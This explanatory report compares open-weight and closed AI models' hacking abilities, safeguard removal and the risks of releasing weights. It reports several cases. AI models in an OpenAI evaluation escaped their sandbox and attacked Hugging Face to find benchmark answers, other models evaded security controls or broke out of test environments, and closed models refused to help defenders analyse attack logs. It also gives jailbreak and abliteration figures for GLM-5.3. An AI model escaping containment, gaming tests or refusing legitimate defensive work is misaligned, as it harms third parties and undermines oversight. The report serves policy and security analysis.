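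Moonshot said that it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability," according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. It also argued that open models help more organisations inspect and secure old software. K3.1 Pro meets Moonshot's standard, since several closed models score higher. But the standard sets no fixed limit, so open-weight models can become more dangerous as closed models improve. Colville notes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that even after Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, the model came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key hacking benchmark.

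Marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what attackers can already do, is better measured against other open-weight models than against closed ones, whose providers can filter requests and ban users. On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro, but the version of K3.1 Pro without the data removal would have beaten both. By that measure, the data removal had a small but real benefit, because it kept Moonshot from giving attackers a better tool than the best open-weight model on its list.

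Ding and Anderson report that other Chinese developers have also been cautious. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. China's commerce ministry had proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, so these firms may have been thinking of regulators as well as safety. Of these measures, only withholding the weights preserves all six of a provider's protections.

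### Tamper-resistant training and staged release

Some researchers try to train models so that later changes to the weights cannot easily restore a dangerous ability. One method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing whenever a harmful subject comes up. A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, but in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, models with circuit breaking failed to answer dangerous questions even when the prompt contained the answer. Models with both defences resisted several kinds of attack better than models with either one. But every combination failed when the team both trained a model further and supplied the information in the prompt.

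Researchers who invent tamper-resistant methods often report that the methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. In independent tests, the best methods last several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues, and the more durable ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Another approach is to teach the model false information about dangerous procedures. O'Brien and colleagues tried this on a large scale and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removing safeguards burdensome.

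A developer can also release a model in stages, first to a small group of testers, then through its own service, and finally as published weights. Until it publishes the weights, it keeps all of a closed provider's powers and can fix a problem or cancel the release. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro on its own service on October 23 and published the weights twelve days later, on November 4. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Such warnings may do more good than watching early users, because an attacker who expects the weights soon can wait for them.

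Technical compromises between releasing weights and withholding them are less advanced. A developer could publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own server. The two parts would have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers might reconstruct the missing layers. The developer could instead publish the model in encrypted form and keep the only means of preparing inputs for it. Current methods of this kind handle models with tens of millions of weights, but Kimi K3 has tens of thousands of times as many.

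Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, which cover testing and tracing as well as training data, tamper resistance and staged release. They want developers to measure what a model can do after a determined person has modified it, since that is the version attackers will use. They knew of only one frontier open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test beforehand. This gap is probably the easiest to close, because a developer can modify its own model before anyone else does. A developer that tests only the unmodified model may mistake easily removed refusals for a lack of ability.

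Tracing means working out which model someone is running and where it came from. Researchers can hide identifying marks in the weights, or compare two sets of weights to see whether one descends from the other. Both methods could help investigators after an attack, though neither stops one. They could also help platforms such as Hugging Face find models that break their rules, which these platforms struggle to do among the many they host.

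### Failures and theft at closed providers

Supporters of open weights rightly point out that closed providers' protections fail too. People can talk both open and closed models into giving harmful answers, and O'Brien and colleagues expect filters to make such attacks less successful but not stop them all. Some research on removing safeguards by fine-tuning used closed companies' own fine-tuning services. Identity checks also fail. Forkast reports that Anthropic has publicly complained of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

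In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models had evaded security controls and attacked other organisations' websites, according to Ding and Anderson. These were the most serious recent failures. They did not involve customers, and keeping the weights private did not prevent them. The open-weight model Kimi K3 also broke out of one of AISI's test environments, though it did not try to breach other companies' sites.

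How much protection a release removes therefore depends on how well the closed model's safeguards worked. If a skilled attacker can get past a provider's filters in an afternoon, publishing the weights gives that attacker little new. It gives more to people who would have given up at the first refusal or feared that someone was reading the logs. The provider of a closed model can also respond to a failure by closing the offending accounts it finds, changing the filter for everyone, or withdrawing the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. These steps can prevent further attacks, though they can't undo one that has already succeeded.

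Theft is a harder problem for the closed side, because a thief with a copy of the weights escapes the provider's controls just as a downloader does. Distillation doesn't require stealing the weights, and if Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot is true, K3 gained some of Fable's ability that way. Stolen weights would probably reach fewer people than publicly released ones, since a government or criminal group that stole them would gain by keeping them to itself. But those few people could be among the most dangerous users, and one of them could still post the weights online.

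## How good are open-weight models at cyberattacks?

The best open-weight models are about four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, a smaller gap than in 2025. In July 2026, Kimi K3 failed to turn any of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into a complete exploit (working code that makes a system do what an attacker wants). GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, succeeded in about one attempt in eight. Nearly all the evidence comes from test systems that nobody was defending, so it is a better guide to the models' skill than to how many real attacks would succeed.

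### Three kinds of test

Short skill tasks each test one ability, such as breaking into a website, cracking weak encryption or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI uses 70 of them to compare models over time, and grades each by the experience a person would need to solve it. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight suit an expert with more than ten.

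Exploit-development tests start from a known flaw and measure how much damage a model can do with it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the JavaScript in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The weakest exploits only crash V8. Stronger ones read and write the computer's memory at will, or control which instructions the program runs next. The most powerful achieve arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code they like.

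The third kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, each depending on earlier ones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model can do well on short tasks and still fail here, because it also has to keep track of a long plan and recover from its mistakes.

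### GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3

AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking abilities in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of the 70 skill tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older.

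The open models did worse on The Last Ones, where AISI ran each model ten times with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and not among the best closed models at hacking. AISI puts less weight on these results because it has only a few cyber ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for a particular step or lost track of a long task.

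Together, the two kinds of test gave a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them.

Two other groups came to similar conclusions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body within the standards agency NIST, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which again implies a lag of four months. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research estimated a lag of about 5.7 months from 291 tasks. It rated each model by how long a human would need to do the tasks the model can handle, and found that this time had doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024. Because the lag equals the doubling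 time, the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as those the best closed models could.

Attacks with open models also cost much less. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI's full-length runs on The Last Ones cost about $85 each with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Lower prices matter because a model that fails once may succeed if it can keep trying. In the Lyptus study, raising GPT-5.3-Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million increased the length of the tasks it could handle from about 3 hours to 10.5 hours. But extra spending doesn't always help. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 despite its large budget.

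AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, according to results NIST released on July 23. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. With only ten attempts, a single success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The testers concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

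K3 did much worse at exploit development. It achieved arbitrary code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the most capable models averaged 20. Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes could run only a few of their tests, and they based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. This makes the estimate less certain than those for other models.

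### GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks for safety work. According to Xataka's *Z.ai entrenó GLM-5.3 para programar mejor*, the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and all the improvements came from about a month of further training that included practice at finding software flaws. Z.ai said it had not expected the model's hacking skills to improve so much. On ExploitGym, a test that counts only completed exploits, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks within a standard two-hour budget, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. Another group with enough computing power and suitable practice tasks could probably improve any strong open-weight model in a similar way. Tests of a model as released may therefore underestimate what attackers could eventually do with it.

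CAISI published its assessment on September 17. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking that it had tested, and put it about four months behind the best American models, according to IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic*. GLM-5.3 solved 40.4% of the tasks on SEC-Bench Pro, 9.4% on ExploitGym and 7.7% on OSS-Fuzz. CAISI combined results from four benchmarks into one index, using a statistical method that estimates both the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model. On this scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about ten in eleven.

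Anthropic published its own study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on September 29. The company describes GLM-5.3 as having strong abilities to build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview did. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). On a separate set of 100 exploit tasks that Anthropic keeps private, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed all of them.

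Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model on real software in isolated test environments. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious web page. In another test, the researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one in Chrome. It built a working exploit from them in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and at a cost of $20.40. Security experts guided the models in these sessions, so the results are better evidence of what a skilled attacker could do more cheaply than of what a novice could do.

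GLM-5.3's built-in refusals did little to stop any of this. In Anthropic's simulated attacks, the model went ahead 64% of the time when the researchers claimed to be doing authorised security testing, and 92% when they also wrote the beginning of its reasoning. Fasano and colleagues say that the same simple techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers then removed most of the refusals from the weights by "abliteration", which finds the pattern inside a model associated with refusing and removes it. This took about 2,200 hours of chip time and $4,400 worth of tokens, though Anthropic thinks an experienced team would need only about 600 hours. Afterwards the model refused 2% to 3% of harmful requests on two standard tests, and its general performance barely fell.

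Irregular, a security research firm, tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out longer attacks. The firm's 13 scenarios draw on real incidents, and each requires the model to choose a route through a simulated network, complete several steps that depend on one another and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. The model refused none of the tasks. In the successful attacks, it built its own connections between parts of the network, operated several machines at once and repaired its own scripts when they broke.

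Closed models were well ahead on this kind of work. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another result of 12 out of 12. The scenarios differed slightly, so the exact gap is uncertain, but that is unlikely to explain the difference between three out of 13 and nine out of ten. Irregular had first seen progress like GLM-5.3's in GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months on long attacks. AISI had also found a longer lag on its range than on short tasks.

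### Why "close to Mythos Preview" and "four months behind" can both be true

Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview largely agrees with CAISI's estimate that the model is four months behind, although Anthropic's finding sounds more alarming. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, so matching Mythos Preview would put GLM-5.3 four months behind.

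The ExploitBench counts are also too close to rank the two models. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2% of its attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The models may still differ. The 95% confidence interval runs from Mythos Preview being about 3 points worse to about 6 points better, and at the upper end it would succeed about 1.5 times as often as GLM-5.3. The calculation also treats all attempts as independent, but each model's 410 attempts were ten tries at each of 41 flaws, so the result applies better to these flaws in V8 than to software in general.

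Z.ai's own ExploitBench figures differ greatly from Anthropic's. The company reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5, Anthropic's later model. CAISI scores ExploitBench with up to 16 markers of progress per flaw, from reaching the vulnerable code to running code of the attacker's choice, and reports the share of markers the model achieved. A model can therefore score well above zero without building a complete exploit, as Kimi K3 did with 32%. Z.ai seems to use the same scale, since its score for GLM-5.2 was 24.4% and the joint British and American tests gave that model 24%.

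On that scale, too, GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2% in CAISI's tests. Moonshot published ExploitBench scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro and several closed models, and it lists the same 54.4% for GLM-5.3, so its scores probably count partial progress as well. K3.1 Pro's 74.7% therefore doesn't mean it can fully exploit three quarters of the flaws.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, scores where the best closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier. Part of the disagreement may come from the uneven progress of closed models. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in February, and Mythos Preview followed in April with one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had observed. If GLM-5.3 is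 better than the February models and slightly worse than Mythos Preview, its lag can correctly be given as six months, counting from the last closed models it beats, or four months, counting from the first one that beats it.

| Tester | Open-weight model | What the estimate rests on | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short skill tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short skill tasks | 5 months |
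| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Index of several benchmarks | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models up to spring 2026 | 291 tasks | 5.7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Index of four benchmarks | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

Mythos Preview also changed after its launch. The version that AISI tested in April completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and reached step 22 on average. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed it in six of ten attempts in May and also solved a second range that no earlier model had solved. A model that matches Mythos Preview on ExploitBench may therefore not match either version on a whole network. Irregular's results suggest that matching them on a whole network would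 be harder for GLM-5.3.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed models at finding software flaws, and most of the remaining gap is in exploiting them. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that, by Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. In CyberGym, the model receives a description of a known flaw and the program's code, and must trigger the flaw, usually by crashing the program. On ExploitGym, which requires more than a crash, Mythos 5 completed 181 tasks in the standard time and GLM-5.3 completed 105. The security company Semgrep had already found in June that GLM-5.2 was roughly as good as Mythos at detecting flaws, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*.

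Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a newer test that supports the same conclusion. The Israeli firm A Security, which published the results on November 23, compared two open-weight models, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, with five closed ones from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The firm built new web applications, planted 14 flaws in each and protected them with firewalls and limits on how often a visitor could send requests. It then ran the same four-agent attack system three times with each model in charge. V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 86%, and the other closed models did worse.

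V4.1 Flash was also the cheapest, at $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models. GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, cost $10.49, so open weights don't guarantee a low price. These figures cover only part of the cost of a full scan.

The margin at the top is small. In an application with 14 flaws, the difference between 93% and 86% is one flaw. The comparison also left out Anthropic's models. Still, no model could have seen these applications in training, so the results are better evidence than tests on famous open-source programs. The test covered flaws in websites, though, and a model that finds them may be much less able to take over a browser or a company's whole network.

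### How the tests differ from real attacks

The Last Ones range has no security staff or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also built in a path through the network that is certain to work, which a real network may not have. An attack that sets off alarms can succeed in the test, but a well-run company might shut the attacker out within minutes. The test is more realistic for the many hospitals, schools and small firms that have no one watching for alarms.

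Memory can also make a model look better than it is. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had evidently seen much of the original code in training, and it kept using memorised code even when the testers forbade it. Code it reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that reviewers examined. A model can find a planted flaw by comparing the code with the original it memorised, without understanding why the change is dangerous. Sometimes the memory provided an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a finding the model had already made, so the score can't be corrected by simply removing those runs. Irregular saw the same effect in closed models, so memory distorts absolute scores more than it distorts the comparison between open and closed models.

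The government institutes tested closed models with their outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off. This is the right way to compare ability, but criminals have to get past those safeguards to use a closed model, so an open-weight model that is four months behind may be the most useful one available to them. CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, but the model never refused on the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. It did refuse most requests that stated a malicious purpose.

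Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued that unsafeguarded models are dangerous, so it had a commercial reason to report that GLM-5.3 is both powerful and easy to misuse. Z.ai had its own reason to publish high scores. CAISI sells no models, so its tests are a useful check on both companies. It also ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking, at about the level of a closed model from April. Irregular's finding that the model refused nothing supports Anthropic's account of the safeguards. The new exploits that Anthropic's researchers built with the model matter most for judging how dangerous it is, but they have had less outside checking.

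### The lag as time to prepare

AISI treats the lag as preparation time. When a closed model reaches a new level of hacking ability, defenders with access can use it to find flaws, and developers can fix them before anyone can download a model of similar ability. Anthropic used the months after April this way. According to Fasano and colleagues, organisations given Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing programme found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before GLM-5.3 appeared.

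Four months is not long for this work. A discovered flaw stays dangerous until the developer has written a fix and users have installed it. Organisations outside the programme could do little in that time except install fixes and improve their ordinary security. Defenders also can't start until they get access to a new model, so they have less time if a closed developer shares it late.

Open-weight models could also become more dangerous without catching up. If the difficulty of the tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every six months or so, each new open-weight model will be far more capable than the last, even if the lag stays the same. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's jump in ability. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. By early November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored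 just below the figure that Z.ai reported on the same benchmark for Mythos 5, a model from June. Both scores come from developers and count partial progress, but the scores suggest that defenders had about five months to prepare for that level of ability too.

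## Do attackers or defenders gain more from open weights?

Open weights help both attackers and defenders, and the public record does not yet show which gains more. Organisations with security staff and up-to-date software gain a tool they can use on private data without permission, while owners of systems that nobody updates mostly face more capable attackers. Criminals used open-weight models in real attacks in the autumn of 2026, but they also used closed ones, often in the same attack.

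### Marginal risk

A release matters only as far as it makes things worse or better than they would otherwise have been. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, called the added danger marginal risk. In symbols, their definition amounts to:

ΔR = E[H | release, M, T, D₁] − E[H | no release, M, T, D₀]

H is the harm from one kind of misuse, such as ransomware, over a fixed period. E[H] is the expected harm, the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes. M is the set of models people can already use, open or closed, and T is the set of other tools, such as search engines and free hacking software. D₀ is the set of defences that would exist without the release, and D₁ is the set that would exist with it, including any that defenders build using the new model. If D₁ is much stronger than D₀, marginal risk can be negative, meaning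 the release prevents more harm than it causes.

Kapoor and colleagues ask anyone who claims that a release is dangerous to name the threat and the likely attackers, describe the existing risk and defences, give evidence that open models add to the risk, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state their assumptions. They checked seven published studies of misuse against these requirements and found six incomplete. They also used the method to assess automated searches for software flaws and judged the added risk low. Attackers already had free tools for this, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no criminals who had successfully used open models for it.

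That judgement, made in February 2024, explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. Models that can build complete exploits on their own put the last assumption in doubt. Releasing a frontier model's weights also weakens the first, because attackers get the tool on the same day as defenders.

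The main weakness of marginal risk as a guide to policy is that small additions accumulate. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each release raises expected harm by 10% over the previous level. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but together the ten releases multiply expected harm by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰). Tse and colleagues add that a comparison made at release does not establish how much harm a model could do later, after other people have fine-tuned it. They recommend deciding in advance what should trigger a new comparison.

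Supporters of open weights can reply that defences also improve between releases. If patching and better monitoring cut expected harm by 9% after each release, ten releases leave it almost where it started. They can also reply that withholding a model achieves little if a competitor publishes a similar one a month later. This second reply is a good defence of a single developer's decision, but it works less well for a government, which can set one rule for all ten releases and so should compare the whole series with a baseline from a fixed date.

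AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (August 2025) adds that governments should restrict open models only on solid evidence of harm, since others can also reduce the danger. For example, banks can block suspicious payments and security companies can fix flaws. The essay relied partly on the claim that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", which was easier to believe before Mythos Preview. The demand for evidence is still reasonable, but if the evidence arrives after a model's weights are released, nobody can withdraw the model.

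### How open weights help defenders

Security work involves material that organisations do not like to share, such as unreleased source code, descriptions of unfixed flaws, and logs that contain passwords. With a self-hosted model, they can analyse this material without sending it outside the organisation. Defenders also know their own systems better than an intruder does, and Kapoor and colleagues expected that analysing signals from those systems at machine speed would help defenders more than attackers.

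Z.ai made a version of this argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, as Baptista and Chen reported. The company wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield" and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The scanning offer is useful, but a company with a closed model could run the same service, and OpenAI does something similar with its Patch the Planet programme.

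A stronger argument is that open weights let people test software and models without a developer's approval. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it. A security team could attack its own products in the same way. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert, who runs the Agentic AI Foundation, answered him at the Web Summit in Lisbon that everyone can see the flaws in open models, which also allows people to fix them (Cybernews, *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*). Gilbert's point is only partly right for weights, because anyone can keep a copy of the flawed version after a fix is released.

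Defenders also complain that closed models refuse legitimate work. David Sacks said in July that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would not handle, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Sacks was campaigning for open models at the time. A break-in at Hugging Face provides a much better documented example.

### The Hugging Face incident

In early July, OpenAI used the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well several of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. To find the limits of their ability, it reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters it uses on its public service (OpenAI, 2026). Joshua Saxe, who formerly led AI security work at Meta, described the episode to ChinaTalk as a training run, but OpenAI calls it an evaluation.

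The test environment had no direct internet access. The models could install software only through Artifactory, a program that stores copies of software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, used it to get out, and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the benchmark's answers and went looking for them.

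The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 9 to July 13. The models operated from a service that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left unprotected. They broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of its processing machines, then collected passwords and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) counts about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The models seem to have been fairly careful, since they ran every potentially destructive cloud command with a setting that only simulates the result.

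Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it already used language models to sort through security alerts. To work out what the intruder had done, its staff gave the attack logs to leading closed models through their APIs. The models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands and exploit code. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), none of the stolen credentials in the logs left the company during this analysis. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models.

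Neither company knew at first who was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was affected. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its own investigation. When it learned that they were already cancelled, it realised that its models were the attackers (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI announced this the next day.

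*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, treats the incident as the reverse of what frontier labs had been saying, because a closed model attacked and an open one helped with the defence. The incident proves that a closed model can refuse to help defenders when they most need it and that an open-weight model can help instead, but not that only an open-weight model could have done so. OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives approved defenders fuller use of its models. If Hugging Face had already belonged to such a programme, a closed model might have read the logs without refusing.

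But trusted access only helps victims that the supplier approved before the attack. The victim also has to send the supplier its logs, including any passwords in them. Hugging Face could have ended up sending evidence of the break-in to the company whose models had carried it out. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

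GLM-5.2 was good enough to reconstruct the attack even though it was some months behind the frontier at hacking. Defenders who need a model to read logs may therefore get most of the benefit from open weights that lag well behind the frontier. To find new flaws in their own software, however, defenders need as much skill as the attackers have.

The attack itself provides little evidence about open weights. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* describes a split between AI safety researchers, who mostly see a failure to make models behave as intended, and security practitioners, who mostly see a company that neglected basic precautions.

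### Slow repairs and the head start from Project Glasswing

The case that open weights favour attackers depends mostly on how slowly people repair software. For example, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, had known about an underlying weakness since 2024 but could not work out how anyone would exploit it. The security firm Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's models on July 30, 2026, and found an exploit on August 11. The official fix took another ten weeks, until October 21, because it required large changes to PHP's core, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. Versions 8.1 and older received no official fix.

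Someone leaked details of the flaws, known as PHP2Shell, before the patch was ready, and volunteers did much of the repair work. In *Black October*, Sundararajan reports that the chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, said attempted attacks rose from thousands to millions. The title is the name security workers gave to a month of serious disclosures.

A fix also has to reach the people who need it. In mid-October, Linux kernel maintainers fixed a flaw that could give an attacker complete control of some servers over the internet. On October 31, Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the most widely used versions of Linux, still listed themselves as vulnerable, Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed and saw someone apparently scanning for them. A published fix gives attackers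 a strong hint about the flaw. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3-Flash turned public information into a working exploit in eight hours, which suggests that defenders have little time once a fix is published.

SecureWorld quotes a warning that cheap open-weight attack tools will do the most damage to security cameras, door controls and building heating systems, because their owners often do not know what they have installed and rarely update it.

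Attackers also need to succeed only once. If a company has 100 machines and each has a 99% chance of receiving a fix in time, the chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, assuming that the delays are independent. Layers of defence reduce this risk, because getting into one machine is seldom enough. Lambert makes the same point about Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, which works only if the attacker can also get people to visit a malicious page.

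AI is adding to the backlog of software flaws waiting to be fixed. Large technology companies and open-source projects used to report a couple of dozen critical flaws a month and now typically report 600, according to Epoch AI figures cited in Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026). In October OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel for flaws, and it produced 948 working exploits for about $1,279 each. All of them let someone who already has some access to a computer take full control of it. During the ten-day search, other contributors fixed just over 100 different flaws of the same kind, Hackaday reports. OpenAI is sending the most serious flaws it found to the maintainers first. The outcome would have been much worse if a criminal group had run the search.

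Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. It began on April 7, the day Anthropic announced the model (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Fasano and colleagues say the purpose was to give defenders a head start before malicious actors had similar models, and that with GLM-5.3 "those models have now arrived."

Defenders had a head start of nearly five months, from the announcement in April until Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. Z.ai's own delay for safety work gave them two weeks. Judging by PHP, two weeks is too short to repair a difficult flaw, while five months is long enough to write the fix but not to get everyone to install it. An immediate open release of Mythos Preview would have given defenders no head start.

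Glasswing had limits too. Anthropic chose the participants, which is the exclusion Z.ai complained about, and defenders have a head start only while open models lag. Glasswing therefore supports letting defenders use a model before anyone publishes weights of similar ability, but it only weakly supports keeping such weights private forever.

Some of the advantage remained after GLM-5.3 came out. Once the PHP flaws were public, the security firm Hacktron tested how quickly models could adapt an exploit written for one server to work on another. Closed frontier models did it in hours, but the open models it tried could not, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*. Hacktron expects that gap to narrow. Saxe regards open-weight models as a serious danger, but he thinks AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers, both in removing old bugs and in monitoring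 networks.

### What attackers have done with open and closed models

On October 6 Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought it had reached the level of ability that made Mythos Preview frightening. He argued that if someone had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, there would have been more attacks, but the world would have been "more or less fine". He wrote that the prediction of catastrophe was testable and seemed to be failing. No serious public attack had been attributed to GLM-5.3 by then, and Lambert added that public information tied most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3 riesgo cibernético*).

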